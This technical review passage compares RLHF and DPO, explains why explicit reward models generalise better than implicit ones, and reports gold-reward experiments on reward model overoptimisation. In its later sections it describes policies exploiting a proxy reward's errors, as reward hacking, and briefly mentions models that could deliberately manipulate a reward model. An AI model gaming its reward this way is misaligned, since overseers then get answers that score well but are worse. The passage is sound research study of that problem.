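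Varied data can't be essential to the two-step route's advantage, though reward models might also make better use of it. The human pairs contain summaries from many models, so *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* replaced them with a narrower set, in which the fine-tuned policy wrote two summaries of each post and GPT-4o chose the winner. Offline DPO on these pairs reached 56.8%. The two-step route, online DPO, still did better, reaching 58.8% from the fine-tuned model and 65.2% from the offline policy.

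This test also gives some support to Tang's explanation. When the offline pairs came from the fine-tuned policy, the gap between the two routes from the same starting point shrank from 6.4 points to 2.0. The labeller also changed, so the source of the answers may not be the only reason. The 65.2% is hard to interpret because that policy had twice as much training as the offline one, and the test included no two-pass offline run for comparison.

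As a control, a developer could train the policy to match the explicit reward model's scores on the *stored* answers, which would separate the value of the reward model from the value of new answers. Reward distillation does this, although Swamy and colleagues saw no clear way to use a reward model in offline training. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes how developers first train an explicit preference model on the pairs, then fit the policy's implicit reward to that model's outputs by minimising the squared error.

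### The explicit reward model was the better classifier

The remaining explanation is that explicit reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers. To test this, *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* trained three kinds of reward model from the same checkpoint on the same pairs. The first was an explicit reward model, and the second was DPO's implicit one. The third used the policy's log-probability of an answer without subtracting the reference policy's, to show what the reference policy contributes. The table gives the likelihood each model assigned to human choices on held-out pairs, where guessing scores 0.5.

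| Reward model | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.593 | 0.610 |
| Implicit, no reference policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Implicit, as in DPO | 0.526 | 0.545 |

These figures depend on confidence as well as ranking. A reward model that puts every pair in the right order by a tiny margin would score barely above 0.5, and DPO's small β and low learning rate favour small margins. Best-of-n avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores. The policy writes n summaries, and GPT-4o judges the one the reward model scores highest. With n up to 25 and samples from either the fine-tuned or the offline DPO policy, the three reward models ranked in the same order as in the table once n was large enough.

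Choosing among the DPO policy's samples with its own implicit reward improved its results, but choosing with the explicit reward model worked much better. The explicit model therefore generalises better, but Swamy and colleagues point out that this itself needs explaining. The explicit model already did better on pairs of the kind it had trained on, and the theorem doesn't explain why two models with the same starting point and data should differ there.

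### Judging may be simpler to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on a generation–verification gap, meaning that for many tasks a rule for judging answers is simpler than a rule for producing good ones. They give the example of a maze. A few examples can teach the rule for judging a route, which is that it should reach the exit without passing through a wall, but walking the maze requires knowing which way to turn at every junction.

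Language models have a similar asymmetry. An explicit reward model scores a finished answer, whereas an ideal policy needs a score for each possible next token that sums up every way the answer could continue. With β = 1 and a reference policy that treats all answers alike, this score is

Q(next token) = log of the sum of exp(reward) over all answers that continue from it.

Suppose answers are two tokens long, and those that begin with X have rewards of 2 and 0, while those that begin with Y have rewards of 1 and 1. The exponentiated rewards sum to 8.4 for X and 5.4 for Y, so the ideal policy begins with X 61% of the time, although both have an average reward of 1. The reward model never has to compute these sums, but the policy has to account for them correctly at every position of a 53-token summary.

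This is consistent with the equivalence theorem, because two descriptions of the same preferences can differ in how easy they are to learn. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones. If the true reward is simple, the reward model will probably learn a simple function, and the second step then returns a policy that is ideal for it. The two-step route therefore searches only among policies that are ideal for some simple reward, while offline DPO searches among all policies. Swamy and colleagues proved that, if the second step is exact, the two-step route gives the same result as fitting a policy directly to the preference pairs within that smaller set. They know of no other practical way to restrict the search like this. The advantage should vanish with unlimited data.

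Best-of-n tests offer some evidence that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. A reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. A larger policy, however, clearly improved the results. This evidence is limited because the size of network needed to learn a function is only a rough guide to how complicated the function is, and the same noisy labels may have limited all the reward models.

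#### Two tasks where the advantage disappeared

A sharper test uses tasks where judging is no simpler than writing. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* first cut the summaries to two words. With so little text to plan, a policy can choose the words almost directly from the reward. GPT-4o wrote the training pairs, picked the winners, wrote the reference summaries and judged the results on 6,000 posts. Offline DPO won 21.9% of comparisons, and adding a round of online DPO raised this to 23.2%, a gain of 1.3 points. The same step had added 9.6 points with full-length summaries.

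The other test used a more complicated reward, ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a reference summary appear in the same order in the generated one. Neither model was given the reference summary, so an accurate reward model would have to encode that summary for every post, and a model that encoded it could also generate it. Offline DPO scored 0.354, adding online DPO gave 0.352, and a second pass of offline DPO gave 0.358.

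Swamy and colleagues predicted both results, which supports their explanation, but each result also has a simpler one. Twenty-five two-word summaries sampled at a low temperature probably include many duplicates, so the best and worst may hardly differ. In the ROUGE-L test, a reward model that cannot predict the hidden text gives poor labels, which would remove the benefit of online training under almost any theory. The graph experiment in the next section is more direct evidence against one version of the gap explanation.

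All these experiments used a single dataset of forum posts, and the policies had at most 6.9 billion parameters. They show that training a reward model first can produce better policies from the same human labels than direct training does, which we wouldn't expect from the information argument alone. They didn't measure the gain for long answers or current models. Swamy and colleagues expect it to grow in tasks that need longer planning, such as multi-turn conversations and work by AI agents, but they didn't test this.

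### When each route should win

The equivalence theorem assumes that the networks can represent what they need to learn. Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, but still assumed unlimited data and exact optimisation. They judged policies by true reward minus the KL penalty.

| | Policy network can represent the ideal policy | Policy network cannot |
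|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | Both routes reach the ideal policy | Two steps do at least as well, and sometimes better |
| Reward model cannot | One step does at least as well, and sometimes better | Either can win; they tie if both networks can represent the same reward functions |

The result in the top-right cell arises because DPO chooses the policy whose implicit reward best predicts choices between answers from the reference policy, while the second step of RLHF chooses the policy with the highest reward after the penalty. An unrestricted policy can do both, but a limited one may have to give up reward to predict choices that matter little. In the bottom-left cell, the reward model loses information that the policy could have used, a loss that the data processing inequality allows.

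Shi and colleagues also analysed online DPO, but in their analysis the labels on fresh pairs follow people's true preferences. In the summarisation experiment, a reward model trained on old pairs supplied those labels, so what Swamy's group call online DPO counts as a two-step method here. With true labels, online DPO can beat both other methods in the bottom-right cell, but it cannot always close the gap in the top-right cell. Shi and colleagues cite the ROUGE-L result as an example of that failure because they think the policy network was too limited. The result would fit the bottom-left cell at least as well, since the reward model had no access to the hidden summaries.

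Shi and colleagues tested the table with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from 2019, using another model's scores as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO with a perfect reward and a weak policy, but worse with a weak reward model and a full policy. It also did worse when both were weak, which they attribute to the reward model being the weaker of the two.

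Some older disagreements in the literature fit this pattern. According to Shi and colleagues, RLHF beat DPO in Xu's experiments with a perfect reward signal and in a 2024 study led by Hamish Ivison with a good reward model. DPO had beaten PPO in the original DPO paper, where the reward model was relatively weak.

#### Limited data

With a finite number of pairs, the two routes can differ even if both networks are expressive enough. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, studied a simple case in which the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features and the policy's log-probabilities depend on a weighted sum of d_P features. With n pairs, the gap between the trained policy's reward and the best possible reward is roughly

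RLHF: √(d_R/n), DPO: d_P/(βn),

plus a term in both cases for the cost of staying near the reference policy. That cost is proportional to β, so DPO can't make its error small just by choosing a large β. If β is set to √(d_P/n), the DPO term becomes √(d_P/n), and the comparison depends only on the number of features. With 10,000 pairs, 100 reward features and 400 policy features, the terms are 0.1 for RLHF and 0.2 for DPO, and DPO would need four times as many pairs to catch up. At a fixed β, on the other hand, DPO's term shrinks faster as data accumulate.

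Nika and colleagues also considered the case where no weighted sum of the features can match the true reward. In that case, RLHF has an extra error that no amount of data can remove, while DPO can reduce its own extra error by lowering β. This agrees with the bottom-left cell of the table.

In practice, a reward model and a policy are often the same size, so a difference in the number of features may not be the main issue. Shi and colleagues found that DPO can need more data even when both models have d features, if only k of those features affect the reward. An explicit reward model can exploit this sparsity, and its squared error on the pairs falls roughly as k log(d)/n. The policy's token scores mix the reward with the reference policy's behaviour, so they can depend on all d features, and DPO's error falls only as d/n.

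The practical advantage may be modest. Shi and colleagues cite a finding that good reward models can use 4.2% to 7.5% of their features. With 4,096 features, d is then 1.6 to 2.9 times as large as k log(d), ignoring constants that the theory leaves open. The proof covers two-token answers, and the favourable rate requires a slow search for the best small set of features. For a faster method, they guarantee only √(k log(d)/n). The lower limit on DPO's error applies once n is at least of the order of d², where this guarantee is weaker than d/n and so doesn't establish an advantage.

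Their experiment provides more direct evidence. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same GPT-2 checkpoint on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, with separate labels for which answer was better and which was safer. The explicit model did better on both kinds of label as the number of pairs fell.

### Comparisons from 2026

Recent comparisons of online and offline training have had different results, and none of them repeats the design of the summarisation experiment. In *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026), the models predict protein structures and an oracle scores their accuracy on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For one protein, online and offline DPO were about equal with a budget of 100 oracle scores. With 1,000, online DPO averaged 0.708, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. The oracle supplies new information about each fresh sample, so the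 data processing argument gives no reason to expect the two methods to perform equally.

*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) trained Mistral 7B in three rounds and compared it with offline DPO. After a correction for length, the iterative version won 18.4% of comparisons with GPT-4o, against 7.1% for offline DPO. But the iterative version learned from answers written by GPT-4o, and its own answers grew to an average of 7,506 characters, more than five times the original model's, so the result can't isolate the effect of sampling from the policy.

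The apparent exception is *CroCo* (2026), which trained EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, and tested it on Danish tasks. Offline DPO raised the average score by about 0.6 within 200 steps and kept the gain. Online DPO, which used the existing reward model Skywork to score 16 new answers per prompt, stayed within 0.2 of the starting score. *CroCo* attributes this to a feedback loop in which the policy learns to exploit features that the reward model scores too highly.

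The disagreement is partly about terminology. In *CroCo*, offline DPO also learned from the model's own answers, labelled by a reward model, but the dataset was fixed before training. This is close to what Swamy and colleagues call online DPO, which also used a single batch of sampled answers. The two experiments are therefore compatible, since a reward model can be useful for labelling one batch of answers and still become unreliable when the policy trains against it step after step.

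## Graph and paraphrase tests: why the two kinds of reward model generalise differently

The summarisation experiment did not explain why the explicit reward model predicted human choices better than the implicit one, even though both started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same pairs. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) measured how this difference depends on the data. They trained both kinds of model on each of three preference datasets, starting from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They then tested each trained model on held-out pairs from its own training dataset and on five other datasets.

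On the familiar data, the two kinds of model performed about equally well, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of runs. On the unfamiliar data, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of runs, and the implicit model's accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most. When Gemma-7B was trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of labelled conversations, the implicit model scored higher than the explicit one on held-out pairs (75.3% against 71.7%) but lower on average across the other five datasets (66.3% against 68.3%).

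Those datasets differ in both prompts and answers, so Lin and colleagues also changed one at a time, using Gemma-2B. To change the prompts, they trained models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles. To change the answers, they trained models on UltraFeedback and tested them on answers that Llama-3-8B had written to prompts from the same dataset. The implicit model did worse in both tests. The test with new answers is closer to what happens in RLHF.

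The pattern has exceptions. With Gemma-2B trained on Chatbot Arena conversations, the implicit model scored about 1 point higher on two of the five unfamiliar datasets. The training also differed, since the researchers tuned each kind of model separately and trained the implicit models for two passes over the data but the explicit models for only one. Public models show a similar gap in favour of explicit models on *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models generalise across diverse preferences. The implicit reward of Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, averaged 55.4, while three explicit models of similar size averaged 61.9 to 70.0, though these models were all trained on different data.

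### Judging a route without being able to find one

One explanation was that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers before it can recognise them. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a task where judging an answer is far easier than generating one.

A Hamiltonian cycle is a route along the edges of a graph that visits every vertex once and returns to the start. Each prompt listed the vertices and edges of a 10-vertex graph, and each answer put the vertices in some order. The preferred answer was a valid cycle, and the rejected answer used at least one edge missing from the graph. Checking an answer takes ten look-ups. Finding a valid cycle is much harder, because there are 3.6 million possible orders and each cycle accounts for only 20 of them (ten starting points and two directions). Nobody knows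 an efficient method for large graphs.

Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B as an implicit and as an explicit reward model on 1,000 pairs, then tested both on 200 pairs with new graphs. Both models ranked every training pair correctly. On the test pairs, the implicit model's accuracy averaged 99.3% over three runs and the explicit model's averaged 98.0%. The researchers then sampled one answer for each of the 1,200 graphs from the implicit model's policy, and no answer in any run was a Hamiltonian cycle. Results were similar for graphs with 8 or 12 vertices and for other values of β.

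The difference of 1.3 points amounts to fewer than three test pairs, so the two kinds of model were about equally accurate. Ranking two routes may also be easier than checking one thoroughly. The graphs had about 17 of the 45 possible edges, so a random ordering of the nodes follows a real edge at only about four of its ten steps, and a rough count of real edges would often be enough to reject it. This shortcut would help both kinds of model, but the explanation still doesn't hold, because the implicit model judged routes well even though its policy failed completely at generating them.

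#### The theorem behind the result

The proof constructs a policy that ranks answers perfectly but generates them badly. It starts with the reference policy, multiplies the probability of every correct answer by exp(δ/β), and rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Every correct answer then has an implicit reward exactly δ higher than every wrong one, so the ranking is perfect. But the policy's chance of generating a correct answer has grown by a factor of at most exp(δ/β).

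Suppose the reference policy answers correctly one time in a million, with β = 0.01 and δ = 0.02. The factor is e^2, or about 7.4, so the new policy answers correctly only about seven times in a million, even though it judges every pair correctly.

The guarantee weakens as the margin grows. With δ = 0.2, the factor is e^20, or about 485 million, and after rescaling the same policy answers correctly 99.8% of the time. Any policy whose implicit reward for the correct answer exceeds that of every possible wrong answer by this margin must answer correctly at least this often. Preference training doesn't require such a margin, because it compares correct answers only with the wrong answers in the pairs. The policy can widen the margin on those pairs while shifting probability to answers that appear in none of them, as in likelihood displacement. This probably explains how the trained policy could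 rank routes so accurately without ever writing a valid one.

### Scores that follow meaning and scores that follow words

If the burden of generating isn't the cause, something else must make implicit models less accurate. Razin and colleagues looked for it in how one training update changes the score of an answer outside the training pair. They assumed that the network's internal representations of text stay fixed and that only the last layer learns. For an explicit reward model, the change is then

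change in score = s × h(new) · (h(preferred) − h(rejected)),

where h is the representation of the prompt with a whole answer, the dot is an inner product, and s is a positive step size. The words of the new answer matter only through h. Pretrained models tend to give similar representations to texts with similar meanings, so a paraphrase of the preferred answer should gain as well.

An implicit reward model's last layer has a separate vector for each token. Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and in the training pair "Yes" beats "No". "Certainly" means the same as "Yes", and "Nope" the same as "No", but neither appears in the pair. Let h be a single number that measures agreement, and let the explicit model's s be 0.5. In the implicit model, suppose the update raises the policy's score for "Yes" by 1 and lowers its score for "No" by 1.

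| Answer | h | Change in explicit score | Policy's probability, before and after | Change in log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (preferred) | 1 | +1.0 | 40% → 72.6% | +0.60 |
| Certainly | 0.9 | +0.9 | 20% → 13.4% | −0.40 |
| No (rejected) | −1 | −1.0 | 30% → 7.4% | −1.40 |
| Nope | −0.9 | −0.9 | 10% → 6.7% | −0.40 |

The explicit model has learned to prefer "Certainly" to "Nope" without seeing either. The implicit model still gives the two words equal rewards, because both lost probability to "Yes" in the same proportion. That loss also lowered the implicit reward for "Certainly", although it means the same as the preferred answer.

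Razin and colleagues proved that this holds throughout training when every answer is a single token and the representations are fixed. The implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50%, however well the model fits the training set. The explicit model can rank such pairs correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad ones.

For longer answers, the implicit model's update sums contributions from every pairing of a token in the new answer with a token in a training answer. When the training answer is the preferred one and the text surrounding the two tokens has similar representations, matching tokens raise the new answer's reward, but different tokens can lower it. This is most likely when each token would have fitted well in the other's place. Paraphrases contain many such substitutions, so training on one wording can lower the reward of another.

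Real training also changes the representations, so the researchers trained all the parameters in their experiments. They wrote four answers that agree with a statement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four that disagree, such as "My judgement: no". They then trained four small language models on 80 prompts to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original answers perfectly, even on new prompts. When the answers were reworded as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models were still 100% accurate, but the implicit ones were only about 2% accurate.

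A score of 2%, so far below 50%, means that the implicit models almost always ranked the wrong answer higher. The wording may explain this, because half of the rejected answers in training began with "My", and so did every paraphrase that expressed agreement. A model that had learned to lower the probability of "My" as an opening word would give those paraphrases lower scores. The result is therefore good evidence that implicit models depend on particular tokens, but other paraphrases might have given a score nearer 50%.

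### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

In the larger experiment, Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They checked that both kinds fitted the training pairs about equally well. They then used GPT-4.1 to reword the test answers with as little overlap with the originals as possible, or to translate them into French or Spanish. A manual check of 40 paraphrases found one that had changed the meaning. They also tested the models on mathematics and code, using RewardMATH and two parts of the benchmark RewardBench. The table gives average accuracy over the six language models and three runs of each.

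| Test set | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, original answers | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |

The explicit models were more accurate on every version of UltraFeedback, but the implicit models' accuracy didn't fall more when the wording changed. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of the two kinds by 6.5 and 6.7 points. Translation into French lowered it by 10.7 points for the explicit models and only 3.0 for the implicit ones. The implicit models were already less accurate on the original test answers. Razin and colleagues say this is consistent with their explanation, because ordinary test answers also express familiar kinds of content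 in new words. That is plausible, but then the chat results can't be used to separate sensitivity to wording from a general weakness on chat data.

The experiment with mathematical training data is more convincing. After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, explicit and implicit reward models were equally accurate on held-out pairs, at about 97%. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the explicit models reached 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%, little better than guessing. Both datasets cover mathematics but use different text, and they may differ in more than wording.

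Results from generative reward models suggest that using token probabilities as rewards is not a problem in itself. A generative reward model reads the question and answer, and its reward is the probability of "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. The scored word is "Yes" however the answer is phrased. These models scored 66.7% on the paraphrased chat answers and, after training on RewardMATH, 91.8% on RewardBench's mathematics pairs, far above the implicit models in both cases. The gap between implicit and explicit models remained when the researchers removed the reference policy from implicit models, and when they had explicit models average the representations at every token of the answer instead of using only the last.

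It is still unclear why the implicit models did better on mathematics and code after training on chat, and the advantage may not be general. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback, the explicit model scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning section, which covers mathematics and code, and the implicit one scored 71.7%. After training on Chatbot Arena, the explicit model scored 62.0% and the implicit one 73.6%. A developer therefore can't assume that either kind will transfer better to a new subject.

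### What remains of the simplicity argument

The graph experiment refutes the claim that an implicit reward model must learn to generate good answers in order to judge them. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* comes close to making that claim. In the version submitted to ICLR 2026, Swamy and colleagues argue that implicit models are less accurate because they must learn something "equivalent to a generator" to fit the training pairs. The graph policy fitted its training pairs perfectly without learning to generate good answers, and the main text of that version doesn't address this result.

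They argue more broadly that the two-step route benefits because networks learn simple reward functions from fewer examples. The graph experiment hardly tests this. It used only one size of training set, and both kinds of model were close to 100% accurate, so it could have missed an advantage for the explicit model with 50 or 100 pairs. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation–verification gap may help to explain why policies trained by RLHF outperform those trained by DPO, but they deny that it explains the difference in the reward models' accuracy.

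Other results fit the claim that explicit models need fewer examples. On UltraFeedback's own test pairs, the explicit model led by 10.6 points in the experiment with 2,000 training pairs, but by only 2.7 points when Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B models on roughly 100,000. The two experiments also used different language models and settings, but Shi and colleagues likewise found that explicit models had a larger advantage when data were scarce.

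Dependence on tokens could itself be the reason. An implicit model that learns about "Yes" and "Certainly" separately needs examples of both, while an explicit model can rely on a similarity the network already learned in pretraining. On this view, the explicit model has a simpler function to learn because it can ignore wording, not because it avoids planning an answer token by token. The ROUGE-L test, where the two-step route lost its advantage, is compatible with both accounts. ROUGE-L rewards exact words, so it doesn't disadvantage a model that is sensitive to exact wording. Repeating the graph experiment with far fewer pairs would help decide between the two accounts, since a route through a graph leaves little room for paraphrase.

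### Using a DPO policy to label its own answers

The accuracy results suggest a weakness in methods that label a DPO policy's new answers with its own implicit reward. These answers often express familiar content in words that the stored pairs didn't contain, and an implicit reward model can score them wrongly. If it gives a good paraphrase a low score, the next round of training makes that paraphrase less likely.

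Lin and colleagues measured how this difference in generalisation affects policy training. They trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback with DPO, then ran two more rounds on new prompts. In each round, the policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best and worst to form a preference pair. One run used an explicit reward model trained on UltraFeedback, and the other used the implicit reward of the initial DPO policy. The table shows how often the resulting policies beat GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, after correcting for answer length.

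| Source of labels | After initial DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
| Implicit reward model | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

The policy's own labels still helped a little, as they did when Swamy and colleagues used a DPO policy to choose among its own summaries. But with the same original preference data, the explicit model's labels produced more than three times the gain. In both runs the reward model stayed fixed while the policy changed, so the result doesn't directly apply to methods that recompute the implicit reward from the latest policy in each round.

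## Gold-reward experiments: optimising a policy against a fixed reward model

A fixed reward model can give useful scores early in a policy's training and misleading ones later. To find when the scores become misleading, researchers would need people to rate the policy's answers at many stages of training, for each of many reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made such measurements affordable by replacing the people with another reward model.

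The researchers used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" model, treating its scores as the truth. OpenAI had trained it on human preferences for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. The policy wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The researchers generated 100,000 comparisons this way, held back 10% for testing, and trained "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against one proxy at a time and scored its answers with the gold model, whose scores were not used in the optimisation.

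The policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 or 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average score to 0 and the standard deviation of the gold scores to 1, so a gold reward of 0.8 is 0.8 standard deviations above the starting policy's average. They optimised using either PPO or best-of-n sampling. With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

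### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by d = √KL, where KL is the divergence from the starting policy. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like a distance. Two formulas fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how fast further optimisation erodes the gain. This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient in the policy's objective. Both α and β depend on the method and the reward model.

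The gold reward peaks where the slope of its curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1) and its height is βd.

The KL divergence of best-of-n follows from the number of samples. Let u be the share of the policy's answers that the reward model scores below a given answer. Keeping the best of n samples multiplies that answer's probability by n × u^(n−1), and the average of log u among the chosen answers is −1/n. Therefore

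KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proved that this is an upper bound. The bound is too high when the policy often gives the same answer. If the policy always gives the same answer, best-of-n changes nothing and the true KL is zero.

Suppose a proxy has α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 under best-of-n. The gold reward then peaks at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to about 147 samples.

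| Samples (n) | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

A developer who drew 1,000 samples instead of 147 would use almost seven times as much compute to get slightly worse answers. Quality declines slowly because KL divergence grows only logarithmically with the number of samples.

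For reinforcement learning, take α = 0.4 and β = 0.15. The gold reward peaks at 0.79, where d = exp(1.67) = 5.3 and the KL is 28 nats. The gain is about the same as in the best-of-n example but uses seven times as much KL. These coefficients are invented, but Gao and colleagues did find that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it. A policy can also drift in ways that add KL without affecting the proxy or gold reward, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. Their gold rewards looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy's score, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

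Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it predicted results well up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is more provisional. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small values of d, but the alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

### Why the gold reward falls instead of levelling off

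Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall by itself. If the proxy's score is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both have normal distributions, then the expected gold gain is a fixed fraction of the proxy's gain:

Var(gold)/(Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

With variances of 3 and 1, choosing answers with higher proxy scores raises the gold reward, but by only three quarters of the predicted improvement.

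For the gold reward to fall, the proxy's errors must get worse as the answers become less like its training data, as with answer D in the four-answer example. In an example from Gao and colleagues, longer answers were always better in the training data, so the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. They attribute the β term mostly to errors of this kind and think noise lowers α. This is an interpretation of the curves, since they didn't vary the two kinds of error separately.

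### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were more robust. With the policy and the data held constant, the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's size. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly changed and β fell as the reward model grew. Because the peak depends exponentially on α/β, a small fall in β has a large effect on it. In the example above, reducing β from 0.15 to 0.12 would move the peak from 28 to 106 nats and raise its height from 0.79 to 1.24.

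More comparisons also helped, but the coefficients followed no clean formula. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave a held-out loss of 0.686, four passes over the same data gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. The extra data substantially raised the gold reward after optimisation, while the extra passes didn't change it. There was weak evidence that proxies with the same held-out loss were equally robust, regardless of their size and the amount of data used to train them.

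Gao and colleagues optimised policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, and the larger policy did not seem to exploit the proxy's errors more. It started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but both policies reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also warned that their curves might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, though they thought GPT-3 models could not.

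### What a KL penalty does

A KL penalty made little difference to the highest gold reward the policy reached. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's strength, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, so a strong penalty had the same effect as stopping early. At a given KL, the penalised runs earned higher proxy scores but no more gold reward, so they switched the penalty off in their other experiments. They cautioned that the result might be sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits the size of each update, which already slows the policy's drift.

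*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy, but within that region the policy still maximises the same faulty reward. The paper also notes that some recent large training runs for reasoning have dropped the penalty. One of its two examples used rule-based rewards, so that example is weak evidence about learned reward models, whose errors the penalty is meant to limit.

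If the KL penalty works mainly by stopping the policy early, a good stopping rule should do at least as well. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) trained Llama-2-7B and stopped when a detector found signs of reward hacking. GPT-4 judged the resulting policy better than one trained with the same kind of reward model and a KL penalty.

Moving the reference policy during training has a different effect in practice from weakening the KL penalty, although the two are equivalent in theory. Three rounds with a KL coefficient of 0.3, each using the previous round's policy as its reference, multiply an answer's probability by exp(reward/0.3) three times. One round with a coefficient of 0.1 does the same. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that the proxy rewards did match, but the true reward was significantly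 higher when the reference policy moved. Real training doesn't reach the ideal policy, so the route it takes can affect the true reward. This agrees with the summarisation results of Ackermann and colleagues, where moving the reference policy accounted for most of the improvement.

### The same rise and fall in DPO

Direct methods have no separate reward model to exploit, yet they overoptimise too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO, IPO and SLiC. IPO replaces DPO's loss with the squared difference between the margin and a fixed target, while SLiC's loss falls to zero once the margin is large enough. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise forum posts, using seven KL coefficients for each method. They measured quality by having GPT-4 compare the models'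 summaries with the dataset's reference summaries.

With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference. The runs with the loosest KL constraint peaked after about a quarter of the data. Since their decline began within the first pass, repeated training on the same pairs can't have caused it.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in win rate but are not enough to tell which formula is right.

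The smallest model drifted furthest and deteriorated almost at once, while the largest showed little or no overoptimisation under IPO. In a direct method the policy is also the reward model, so this is consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger reward models were more robust, even though they found that policy size hardly mattered. The usual training statistics couldn't be used to spot the decline, because among models of the same size, neither the loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy on preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate. Correcting for answer length changed the curve but didn't prevent the decline.

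These results show that overoptimisation doesn't require a policy to search for high scores from a frozen reward model, because here the policy never sampled an answer during training. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to limited data. Suppose a dataset contains two contradictory labels, one preferring answer A to B and the other B to A, and does not include a third answer, C. The DPO loss is lowest when A and B have equal implicit rewards. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B meets this condition, but so does one that writes C 99% of the time and splits the remainder evenly between the two. In a small simulation with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data.

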